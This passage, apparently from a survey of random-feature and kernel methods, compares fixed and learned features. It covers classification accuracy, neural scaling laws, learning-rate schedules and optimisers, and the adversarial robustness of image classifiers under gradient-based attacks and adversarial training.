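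The random frequencies explain much of this. Each feature has the form $\cos(w\cdot x+b)$, so its gradient is proportional to $w$. For the Gaussian kernel, $w$ is normally distributed with mean squared length $d/\sigma^2$, and the average squared length over many features converges to this value. For the Laplacian kernel, $w$ has a Cauchy distribution, whose mean squared length is infinite. The average squared length of $N$ draws grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so a wider classifier can contain larger frequencies. These high-frequency features add rapid oscillations to the model's output. The gradient at a point depends on the oscillations right there, while SPSA compares outputs at points some distance apart and so partly averages the oscillations out.

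The Laplacian kernel machine has no such ripples. With logistic loss and $\varepsilon=8/255$ on KMNIST, its accuracy was 85.1% under the gradient attack and higher under SPSA. Its clean accuracy was 92.3%, only 3 points above the 50,000-feature version's. A finite set of features can therefore nearly match a kernel machine's accuracy on clean images and still be far more vulnerable to attack. Rahimi and Recht's guarantee covers the kernel's values but not its gradients.

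### Recursive feature machines

A *recursive feature machine* is a kernel machine that learns its features. It measures similarity with $K(\sqrt M x,\sqrt M x')$, where $K$ is an ordinary kernel and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction in the input counts. Training alternates between fitting the model and updating $M$:

1. Start with $M=I$, so that all directions count equally, and fit kernel ridge regression.
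2. Compute the gradient of the fitted model at every training input and replace $M$ by the average outer product,
$$M\leftarrow\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$
3. Refit with the new kernel and repeat.

The new kernel stretches the directions along which the prediction changes most and shrinks the others, which is feature learning without a neural network. Yadav and colleagues used up to five rounds.

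On SVHN, the learned features improved clean accuracy by 20 points but made the model more sensitive to larger attacks:

| $\varepsilon$ | Gaussian kernel, $M=I$ | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

At $4/255$, the fixed kernel kept 74% of its clean accuracy and the recursive feature machine kept 44% of its own. With the Laplacian kernel, robust accuracy on the image datasets also declined as the number of rounds increased.

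Results on tabular data are mixed. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that obeys the data's constraints, for example by keeping categories valid. Under the weakest version of this attack, the recursive feature machine kept 63.5% accuracy on the Phishing dataset, compared with 42.0% for a fully connected network and 31.1% for the fixed kernel. On the Adult dataset, the recursive feature machine kept only 38.0%, compared with 64.2% for the network and 51.2% for the fixed kernel. Learning features with this method therefore does not always reduce robustness.

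### The clash over width

Yadav and colleagues argue that the gains from width cast doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's theorem, under which width often hurts robustness, applies in practice. They suggest that the theorem is too pessimistic because it assumes isotropic inputs, which vary equally in all directions. But the experiments differ from the theorem's setting in many other ways.

| | Hassani and Javanmard | Yadav and colleagues |
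|---|---|---|
| Training of the random-feature model | adversarial | ordinary |
| Ridge penalty | none, apart from a vanishing one in the proof | tuned |
| Task | regression | classification |
| Measure | squared error under attack | accuracy under attack |
| Inputs | isotropic Gaussian | images |
| Attack | limited Euclidean length | limited per pixel or in Euclidean length |

The change from adversarial to ordinary training is enough to reverse the effect of width, even with isotropic inputs. Take the theorem's setting with ReLU features, $n=3d$, noiseless labels and $\varepsilon=0.5$, but fit the ridgeless model to unperturbed inputs. For $N>n$, Gaussian equivalence gives the squared error $M^2$ and the squared gradient length $\|g\|^2$ as

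$$M^2\approx0.028+0.145\,\frac{n}{N-n},\qquad \|g\|^2\approx0.738+0.326\,\frac{n}{N-n}.$$

Both fall as the model widens. Hassani and Javanmard's formula for the adversarial risk then gives 0.78 at $N=2n$, 0.45 at $N=5n$ and 0.33 at infinite width. With unpenalised adversarial training, the risk in the same problem rises again beyond some finite width and tends to 1. A very wide model trained without attacks therefore has a lower adversarial risk than one trained adversarially without a penalty.

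The theory implies that robustness improves with width under ordinary training above $N=n$, so this improvement does not count against the theorem. The models still do not become fully robust. The gradient length levels off at 0.86, much as the sensitivity did in the simulations of Bombari and colleagues. For $d=784$, this length corresponds to a sensitivity of about 24.

The range of widths also matters. FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST each have 60,000 training images, so with the full training set the ten-class classifiers had at most about one feature per image. They barely entered the overparameterised range, where the theorem's description of memorisation applies. The two-class comparisons crossed $N=n$, with 5,000 and 20,000 features for about 12,000 images. The range of widths cannot be the whole explanation, because Hassani and Javanmard found cases with plentiful data in which increasing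 the width hurts even below $N=n$.

One result from Yadav and colleagues comes closer to testing the theorem. They trained Gaussian kernel logistic regression adversarially, by adding to each example's loss a term proportional to the size of the model's gradient. In the theory, this infinitely wide model would end up predicting almost zero on new inputs if it had no ridge penalty. The trained model reached 88.4% clean accuracy on KMNIST and, in the comparison of smallest successful attacks, withstood larger attacks than any other model. However, it had a small ridge penalty, and training stopped after ten passes through the data, which has a similar effect, so either could have kept its predictions from shrinking to almost zero.

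Measuring only classification accuracy could also hide a collapse, because a model whose outputs have all shrunk towards zero has a large squared error but can still classify correctly if the signs of its outputs are right.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. It would use 2,000 images from two KMNIST classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, and fit the same type of random features with squared loss at widths from $n/10$ to $50n$. At each width, it would compare ordinary with adversarial training, and no penalty with a tuned one. It would then repeat these comparisons on *whitened* images, which are linearly transformed to have equal variance in every direction. The attack should be Euclidean and the same in training and testing, and its size should be the same fraction of the input's length for both kinds of image. Training has to continue until the loss stops falling, since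 stopping early would act as a penalty.

Adversarial training without a penalty is the informative case. If the isotropy of the inputs causes the harm, greater width should hurt performance on the whitened images and improve it on the originals. If the missing penalty causes the harm, greater width should hurt performance on both, and tuning the penalty should remove the harm on both. If greater width still hurts performance on the original images with a tuned penalty, the most likely reason for Yadav and colleagues' different result is that they used ordinary training for their classifiers. Recording both squared error and accuracy would show whether the choice of measure contributes to the disagreement.

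## Accuracy and scaling of fixed and trained features compared

Kernel machines nearly matched a small convolutional network on clean pictures of clothes, but the two models differed in architecture as well as training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers compare a network with the kernel it has when its features stay fixed.

### Networks against their own kernels

*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) compared LeNet with its linearised version at up to 60 times the usual width. At the largest width, the accuracy gap closed on MNIST but remained on CIFAR-10. The linearised networks also had lower training accuracy, so unfinished training may explain some of the gap.

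A kernel with the right structure does well even on CIFAR-10. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020), a kernel built from the same layels as the convolutional network Myrtle10 reached 89.8% accuracy, and the trained network reached 93.4%. Both learned from the original images and their mirror images. Also cropping and masking the training images raised the network's accuracy to 96.0%. Adlam, Lee and colleagues later reached 91.2% with a kernel in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) by expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies.

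A difference in how fast the error falls with more data is harder to attribute to poor tuning than an accuracy gap of a few points. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this rate for a Myrtle network that distinguished dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They trained the network, its NTK at the same width and its infinite-width NTK with the same optimiser, and scaled the weights so that all three would be identical at infinite width. In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples $n$.

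| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| NTK, infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| NTK at the starting weights, same width | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network's exponent remained better than both kernels' at a quarter of the width and at 16 times the width, and with a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower. But with the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network reduced its error only up to some width. Beyond that, its error rose towards that of the infinite NTK, because a wide enough network trains lazily with this scaling of the weights. The finite NTK kept improving as its width increased.

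Vyas and colleagues also fitted the NTK of a trained network to 500 images. The kernel did better the more images the network had trained on, from 1,000 up to about a million. When they trained the network on a fixed number of images and then fitted its NTK to larger datasets, the kernel's scaling exponent remained below the network's. So the network's features keep improving with more data, and a kernel taken at any one point lacks the later improvements. This fits two other findings. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the network's advantage over its linearised version appears mostly on larger training sets. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), linearising a CIFAR-10 network at its trained weights worked much better than linearising it at its starting weights.

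### How the gap depends on the task

The gap varies greatly with the target. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) found in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* that the NTK matched or outperformed a trained network on smooth functions. On sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few of the input's $\pm1$ coordinates, an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's. Parity of $k$ coordinates is a polynomial of degree $k$, the kind of target that fixed features learn most slowly.

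Fixed features can still do *in-context learning*, which people associate with large trained models. The model infers a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used a kernel machine whose inputs each contained seven examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a hidden linear rule and one further $x$ to label. The training inputs used only 16 different rules.

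As the number of training inputs grew, the kernel machine first learned the average of the 16 rules, then something close to ridge regression on the seven examples, which also works for new rules. With still more data it memorised the 16 rules, and its error on new ones rose again. A kernel can learn the middle solution because the simplest estimate of the rule is the sum of $y_ix_i$. Multiplying this sum by the new $x$ gives a polynomial of degree three, and the kernel learns low degrees first.

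When Turnbull and Simon made the training rules look more like Gaussian samples, transformers (the networks behind language models) trained on this task memorised much later, as the kernel theory predicts. However, the kernel's inputs had only 47 numbers, and feature learning does make in-context learning more efficient.

### Where the power law comes from

The error of large networks often falls as a power law in the amount of data, the width or the computation, a pattern called a *scaling law*. Random-feature models reproduce scaling laws if the variance of the data falls as a power law across directions. Wu and colleagues also made this assumption for their weak-to-strong rates.

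Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, give a short version of the argument, which goes back to Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022). Suppose that the $j$-th input direction has variance $j^{-\nu}$ with $\nu>1$, and that the target is $\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ with coefficients of size about 1. A model with $N$ random linear features can match at most about $N$ coefficients, and $n$ examples can determine at most about $n$. If the model learns the $k$ strongest directions and misses the rest, its error is

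$$\sum_{j>k}j^{-\nu}\approx\frac{k^{-(\nu-1)}}{\nu-1},$$

where $k$ is roughly the smaller of $N$ and $n$.

When $\nu=1.5$, the total variance of the target is 2.61. The error is 0.20, or 7.7% of the total, with $k=100$ and 0.02 with $k=10{,}000$. A hundred times more features and data therefore reduce the error tenfold, so the scaling exponent is 1/2. If the computation required is $N$ times $n$, it is best to increase both at the same rate, as developers of language models found by experiment.

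The exponents for data and width can differ. In the model of Sous and Winer, the $j$-th coordinate is zero in most examples, just as a rare word is absent from most texts. If it is nonzero in one example out of $j^2$, then $n$ examples contain nonzero values for only about the first $\sqrt n$ coordinates. The exponent for data is then half the exponent for width, and the best allocation puts more of the computation into data.

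The error also falls as a power of training time. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to that direction's variance, so after $t$ steps it has learned the directions with variance above about $1/t$. For $\nu=1.5$ these are the first $t^{2/3}$ directions, and the remaining error is proportional to $t^{-1/3}$. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) calculate the whole time course for a finite training set. When the weight updates are noisy, the test error reaches a minimum and then rises, and they relate the best stopping time to $\nu$ and the ridge penalty.

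### Learning-rate schedules

Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, and a random-feature model shows why this helps. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $T$ the number of steps, each on a fresh batch of examples with noisy labels. If $t^{-r}$ is the rate without noise, a constant learning rate leaves an error above the noise level of about

$$(\eta T)^{-r}+\eta ,$$

up to constants. The left-hand term is what the model has not yet learned, and the other comes from noise that keeps moving the weights. Balancing them gives an error of order $T^{-r/(1+r)}$, which is $T^{-1/4}$ in the example with $r=1/3$.

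In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) calculated the best possible schedule. In the example, it reduces the error to order $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 10,000. The shape of the schedule depends on the target. If the coefficients $\beta_j$ shrink in the weaker directions, the learning rate should fall throughout training and start lower in longer runs. If they grow, it should stay at the highest stable value for almost the whole run and drop only near the end, a kind of schedule that language model developers already use.

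In Bordelon and Mori's experiments with deep networks, the best starting learning rate for an image classifier stayed about the same in longer runs, as long as the rate fell to zero by the end. For a language model with 125 million parameters, the best starting rate was lower in longer runs. They match these results to the two cases of the theory, but this is weak support because the theory allows both outcomes and they did not measure the language model's spectrum to predict which one would occur.

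*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) analyses a random-feature model in which two quantities determine the loss curve. The sum of all learning rates so far measures progress, and the ratio of batch size to learning rate determines how much noise enters per unit of progress. Wang, Liu and Chen tested this by training language models of 124 and 300 million parameters with plain stochastic gradient descent. Runs with the same ratio had nearly the same loss at equal progress, whether they reached that ratio by changing the batch size or the learning rate. A formula fitted to one schedule also predicted the loss under another.

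Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduce the noise of stochastic gradient descent whether or not a network's features change, so successful prediction does not mean that the language models had fixed features.

### Optimisers

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, asked whether a better optimiser improves the exponent itself. They fitted ReLU random features to data whose $j$-th variance is $j^{-(1+s)}$, using simplified versions of AdamW and Muon, two optimisers common in language-model training. The natural gradient, which here amounts to solving the least-squares problem directly, served as the ideal. The exponents for error against width $N$ were these:

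| Optimiser | $s=0.25$ | $s=1$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| AdamW-like | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Muon-like | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

A value of $s\approx1$ has been considered typical of natural language. Gradient descent learns weak directions slowly. The better optimisers learn all directions at more similar speeds, so they help most when the spectrum is steep.

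However, gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps at every width. With unlimited steps, it would reach practically the same solution as the natural gradient. The table therefore shows how far gradient descent remains from that solution after a fixed amount of training, and does not establish a lasting difference in what the features can represent. If Muon improved the scaling exponent in real language models, its advantage over AdamW would grow with model size. Ramani and Jain cite experiments by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues in which the advantage shrank, from a 1.4-fold saving in computation to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

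The optimiser also has a large effect in other models. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) gives a theory of how models store facts of very unequal frequency. In this theory, the error falls with an exponent below 1 under gradient descent and about 2 under Muon. The optimiser can also change the features a network learns. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured the rank of the representations in GPT-2 models, which is roughly the number of independent directions the representations use. In one frequency range, the scaling exponent of this rank was at least 0.80 with Muon and at most 0.44 with AdamW, whatever the learning rate.

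### When learned features improve the exponent

How feature learning enters scaling laws is still an open question, according to *Spectral Reach* (2026). Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, answered it for one solvable model, a two-layer linear network applied to the features of the initial NTK. If the error falls as $t^{-r}$ with fixed features, training both layers changes the rate to

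$$t^{-2r/(1+r)}\quad\text{for } r<1 ,$$

and leaves the exponent unchanged for $r\ge1$. The exponent nearly doubles when $r$ is small.

A rough argument explains the formula. Once the network has learned $k$ directions, training both layers speeds up learning by a factor of about $\sqrt{\sum_{j\le k}\beta_j^2}$. In the example with $\nu=1.5$ and coefficients of size 1, this factor is $\sqrt k$. The network has then learned $k$ directions when $t\sqrt k\approx k^{1.5}$, which gives $k\approx t$ and an error of order $t^{-1/2}$ instead of $t^{-1/3}$. If the squared coefficients have a finite sum, which is the case $r>1$, learning features speeds up learning by at most a constant factor and does not change the exponent.

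Bordelon and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks fitting functions on a circle and in convolutional networks learning vision tasks. They argue that real datasets usually have $r<1$. The exponents of Vyas and colleagues allow a rough check. Every training step in this theory uses new examples, so data and time are the same resource. Putting the infinite NTK's exponent of 0.213 into the formula gives 0.35 for the network, whose measured exponent was 0.307. The agreement may be partly luck, because the experiment reused its training images and measured classification error.

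The exponent for width does not improve in this model. Bordelon and colleagues let the network reweight its $N$ initial features but not leave the space they span. A network whose first layer can be trained freely can leave that space.

### Features learned one at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied targets that are themselves two-layer networks, with a number of neurons proportional to $d$. The $i$-th neuron's output weight is proportional to $i^{-\zeta}$, with $\zeta>1/2$, so some neurons matter much more than others. They calculated the lowest error that any method can reach with $n$ noisy examples.

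No method can recover a neuron's direction at all until the number of examples passes a threshold, at which the best estimate suddenly becomes good. Once label noise is the main obstacle, a neuron with half the output weight needs four times as many examples. Let $k_c$ be the number of neurons above their thresholds. The lowest possible error is of order $k_cd/n$. While $k_c$ is growing, it is about $(n/d)^{1/(2\zeta)}$, so the error falls as $n^{-(1-1/(2\zeta))}$, which is $n^{-1/2}$ for $\zeta=1$. Once all the neurons are above their thresholds, the error falls as $1/n$.

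Students trained with Adam followed both power laws for $d=200$ and 100 target neurons, though they performed slightly worse than the ideal. Students much wider than $k_c$ did worse because their extra neurons fitted noise. The target's activation function is odd, so the target has no quadratic part. By the polynomial-degree limits, a random-feature model with 200 inputs would therefore need on the order of $200^3$, or 8 million, examples to learn anything beyond the linear part.

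Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, found the same exponent in a much simpler network, which multiplies each input coordinate by two trained weights, $w_i$ and $a_i$. The model is still linear in $x$, with coefficients $\theta_i=a_iw_i$, but a ridge penalty on both layers acts as a penalty on $|\theta_i|$, because the smallest possible value of $a_i^2+w_i^2$ for a given $\theta_i$ is $2|\theta_i|$. This penalty sets small coefficients to zero and keeps large ones.

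This selection is a simple form of feature learning. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions and the true coefficients fall as $1/i$. With $n=d/10$, ridge regression on the raw inputs misses at least 90% of the signal. With the right penalty, the error of the two-weight network falls as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, even while $n$ is far below $d$. If the penalty is too small, the network's error rises again as $n$ approaches $d$, much as in double descent. Both this theory and Nguyen and Barbier's use methods from statistical physics and are not fully proved, but simulations agree closely with their predictions.

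### What architecture adds without training

Much of the accuracy gap between a simple random-feature model and a modern network comes from the structure of the layers, not from training. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, an ordinary Gaussian kernel reached 57.4% on CIFAR-10, and a kernel with Myrtle10's layers reached 87.5%, a gain of about 30 points. Training the network added fewer than four points in the comparison that used mirrored images.

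Language gives a clearer example, because one word can reverse the meaning of a text. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, measured how much a model's features can change when one word does. If a text has $m$ words, each represented by $p$ numbers, the input has dimension $d=mp$, and changing one word moves it by at most about $1/\sqrt m$ of its norm. A random first layer stretches every direction by at most a constant factor, so the relative change in the features is also of order $1/\sqrt m$. For a text of 10,000 words, this is about 1%, up to a constant. In experiments, sensitivity still fell as texts got longer when more random layers were added.

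An *attention layer*, the main component of a transformer, replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all the words. To get the weights, it computes a score for every pair of words and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and makes them sum to one. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, even when the layer's parameters are random, changing one word can alter its output features by a fraction that does not shrink as the text gets longer.

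1. Some replacement vector has high scores with a constant fraction of the other words.
2. The softmax turns these high scores into weights close to one, so all those words put nearly all their weight on the replacement.
3. Their outputs therefore all change together.

The proof requires the number of words to be smaller than $p$, up to logarithms. On film reviews, the sensitivity of random attention features stayed high as the texts got longer, but it declined with length when Bombari and Mondelli replaced the softmax with ReLU.

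Low sensitivity limits what a random-feature model can learn from a single example. Suppose the model gives the same output for two versions of a long text that differ in one word, and is then trained on the first version with label $+1$. If the changed word reverses the meaning, the second version should get $-1$, but the model will predict nearly $+1$, with a squared error close to 4. In experiments, random attention features often brought this error close to zero, though Bombari and Mondelli have not proved that they always can. The theorem does not cover models that already separate the two versions because of earlier training. It also allows the replacement to be any vector of limited length, even one that does not correspond to a real word.

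## Adversarial robustness when the features are trained

Training the first layer changes which input directions affect a network's output, and an attack works only along those directions. How feature learning affects robustness therefore depends on which directions the network learns.

### A quadratic target under three kinds of training

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compared random features, lazy training and full training on a problem that they could solve exactly. The inputs are standard normal, data are unlimited, and $N$ grows in proportion to $d$. The target is

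$$f_*(x)=x^\top Bx-\operatorname{tr}(B),$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Let $E$ be a model's squared error divided by the target's variance, and let $G$ be its mean squared gradient divided by the target's.

For full training, they build on Ghorbani and colleagues' result that a network with $\sigma(u)=u^2$ and output weights fixed at 1 learns the best rank-$N$ approximation to $B$. The table applies their formulas to a target that is the sum of squares over a quarter of the input directions.

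| Model | $E$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random features with no preferred direction, $N/d$ large | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Random features drawn along the relevant directions, $N/d$ large | 0 | 1 |
| Lazy training from a zero starting function, $N\ge d$ | 0 | 1 |
| Full training, $N=d/8$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full training, $N\ge d/4$ | 0 | 1 |

In every row, $E+G=1$. This is close to an identity in this problem, though Dohmatob and Bietti call it a trade-off between test error and robustness. A centred quadratic function of Gaussian inputs has a mean squared gradient of exactly twice its variance. A least-squares fit captures a share $1-E$ of the target's variance, so if the fit is quadratic, it also has a share $1-E$ of the target's mean squared gradient.

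The fully trained network is thus exactly as steep as the function it has learned. The ordinary random-feature model looks more robust because it has not learned three quarters of the target. Bombari and colleagues' comparison of activation functions had the same problem.

Dohmatob and Bietti state in a theorem that, for lazy training, a nonzero random start does not change $E$ but adds the squared gradient of the starting function to $G$. A start that is large relative to the target would then make the model much more fragile without increasing its test error. They report simulations that agree, but the two claims are hard to reconcile if training finds the best fit, because the weight updates can cancel the starting function exactly. When $E=0$, the model equals the target and therefore has the target's gradient.

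A network inherits fragility from its random start only if training leaves some of the starting function in place. This can happen with limited data, but it would normally raise the test error too. Wang and colleagues' attack on lazily trained networks exploits the gradient left over from the random start, and it is better evidence for this kind of fragility.

### Learning the hidden directions first

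Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, studied targets that depend on the input only through $k$ hidden directions,

$$\mathbb E[y\mid x]=g(u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_k\cdot x).$$

They proved that some predictor that uses only these $k$ coordinates has the lowest possible adversarial risk against attacks of limited Euclidean length. The theorem requires the label and the hidden coordinates to be independent of the rest of the input.

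1. Take any predictor $f$ and average its output over the irrelevant coordinates, holding the hidden ones fixed. Call the result $h$.
2. The worst attack on $h$ moves the input only along the hidden directions. It depends only on the hidden coordinates and the label.
3. Use the same attack on $f$. The irrelevant coordinates are independent of the attack, so the average output of $f$ on the attacked input is still $h$. Any spread around that average adds to the squared error.
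4. So $f$ does at least as badly as $h$ under this attack, and its own worst attack can only be more harmful.

Robust learning can therefore proceed in two stages. Ordinary training finds the hidden directions, and adversarial training then fits only the output weights. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that the numbers of examples and neurons needed for the second stage do not grow with $d$. The first stage uses most of the data. For a polynomial of one hidden direction, about $d$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For several directions, their guarantee requires about $d^2$ examples and a condition on the polynomial's curvature.

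This guarantee covers Hassani and Javanmard's setting of a linear target and isotropic Gaussian inputs, with attacks of the same fixed size. It sets a minimum width but no maximum, and the number of examples it requires does not grow with width, so extra neurons do no harm here. But the second stage also limits the norm of the output weights, which has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, and Hassani and Javanmard's calculation has no such penalty. The theorem does not separate the benefit of better features from that of this limit.

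In simulations with $d=100$, 100 neurons and $\varepsilon=1$, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found that adversarial training reached considerably lower adversarial risk when the first layer came from ordinary training than when every layer was trained adversarially from a random start. Each step used new examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. The researchers leave open what features a network learns when all its layers are trained adversarially.

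The independence assumption is unrealistic for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are correlated. If other pixels carry information about a hidden coordinate, a predictor may be able to use them to weaken an attack on that coordinate. The theorem also does not cover attacks that limit the change to each pixel. An attacker who can change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can move $u\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u$. This may be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so another direction could be safer than $u$.

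### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) considered images made of patches, where each class has two features that predict it. The *robust* feature is strong but appears in few patches, and the *non-robust* feature is weak but appears in many. In a picture of a cat, the ears might be robust and the texture of the fur non-robust. The attacker can change each coordinate enough to erase the weak feature but not the strong one.

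They proved that, with ordinary training, a two-layer convolutional network classifies almost every clean test image correctly but misclassifies almost every attacked one, because it learns mainly the non-robust features. Their activation function is cubic near zero, so early in training a neuron's weight on a feature grows at a rate proportional to the sum of the cubes of that feature's strengths over all patches. In their simulation, each image has one patch with the robust feature at strength 2 and 15 patches with the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster. Once the network fits the labels using that feature, the loss is close to zero and the weight on the robust feature almost stops growing.

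Adversarial training starts in the same way. Once the network relies on the weak feature, the training attack ($\varepsilon=1.2$ in the simulation) erases that feature from the training images, and the feature's weight stops growing. The attack can reduce the strong feature's strength from 2 to no less than 0.8, so the strong feature's weight keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, this switch happened at about epoch 150, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

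The result of ordinary training depends on how common each feature is. With three robust patches out of 16, the sums would be 24 and 13, and ordinary training would favour the robust feature.

These data also show when the two-stage method can fail. If two features are each sufficient to predict the label, ordinary training can stop after learning one of them. Fitting new output weights adversarially does not help if the first layer barely represents the other feature. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the first stage to find all the hidden directions. Ordinary training does not specifically favor features that survive an attack, which may be why recursive feature machines became less robust on SVHN as they learned features.

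Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for both kinds of feature in real images. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of the NTK's matrix on the training data, and $\gamma_i$ its eigenvalues. The prediction of a fully trained, infinitely wide network is then a sum of terms

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\,\big(\Theta(x,X)\cdot v_i\big)\,(v_i\cdot y),$$

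where $\Theta(x,X)$ lists the kernel's values between $x$ and the training inputs. They treated each term as a feature and tested it as a classifier by itself, with and without a one-step attack.

On MNIST, and on the cars and planes of CIFAR-10, the terms with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the other terms classified clean images better than chance but failed under attack. Keeping only the robust terms did not produce a classifier that was both useful and robust. Ridge penalties and early stopping also favour the terms with large eigenvalues, so they are unlikely to make a fixed kernel robust by themselves.

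Lazy training learns the terms with large eigenvalues first, so the robust features come first in these experiments, whereas the non-robust ones come first in Li and Li's model. In Li and Li's simulated data, the non-robust feature also has more total strength, with squares summing to 15, against 4 for the robust feature, so a kernel would probably learn it first too. Their data model may therefore misjudge which features dominate real images. However, in their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ordinary training learned mainly non-robust features. They built the test images for each kind of feature from the internal representations of an ordinary or an adversarially trained network, so the two sets of experiments measured different things.

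The kernel also predicts which perturbations fool lazily trained networks. Tsilivis and Kempe computed attacks from the NTK and the training data, without access to the trained weights. On images of cars and planes, these attacks reduced the accuracy of wide two-layer networks to zero, as did attacks computed from the networks themselves.

Adversarial training of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 changed the NTK substantially. The kernel moved further from its starting direction than in ordinary training, but settled within a few epochs. More of its weight was also in its 20 largest eigenvalues. So a fixed-feature theory might describe the later part of adversarial training, but only with a kernel the network has already learned.

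### Width, depth and starting scale

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) varied the width of a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The robustness weight controls the strength of this penalty. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255.

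They split robust accuracy into two requirements: the model must classify the clean image correctly, and no attack may change its prediction. *Stability* is the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the prediction is correct. All figures are percentages except the widths and weights.

| Relative width | Clean accuracy, weight 6 | Stability, weight 6 | Robust accuracy, weight 6 | Best weight | Robust accuracy, best weight |
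|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 12 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 18 | 56.4 |

With the weight fixed at 6, the wider networks were more accurate but less stable. Doubling the width from 5 to 10 made almost no difference to robust accuracy at that weight, but added 0.8 points when each width used its best weight. Tuning made a larger difference with plain adversarial training, where the same doubling lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points at the usual weight and raised it by 1.4 points after tuning. Earlier researchers had chosen the weight of 6 on a smaller network and then used it for wide ones, which hid part of the benefit of width.

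Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a bound from lazy-training theory, under which the gradient grows at most like the square root of the width. In their measurements, the largest gradients during adversarial training generally increased with width, which an upper bound alone cannot establish.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, measured how much a small random shift of the input changes a network's output. For a network with one output, this measure is a fixed multiple of the average gradient length. They trained fully connected networks with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10 on MNIST, without adversarial examples.

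With the usual starting weights, training was lazy, and at every depth the measure first rose and then fell as the width grew. When two-layer networks started with much smaller weights, of order $1/N^2$, training moved the weights far from their initial values, and the measure was significantly lower and fell steadily with width. Greater depth made the output more sensitive with He initialization, a common choice of scale for ReLU networks, and less sensitive with LeCun initialization, which uses weights smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

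These measurements are hard to translate into robust accuracy because an attack changes the predicted class when it moves the output by more than the gap between the two highest class scores. With LeCun initialization, each extra ReLU layer shrinks both the output and its gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ at the start of training. Eight extra layers make the gradient 16 times smaller, but the initial output shrinks equally, so the network may be just as easy to attack. A small initialization scale can also reduce the gradient without making the network more robust if training leaves the outputs small.

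### Robust accuracy at scale

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the $8/255$ attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

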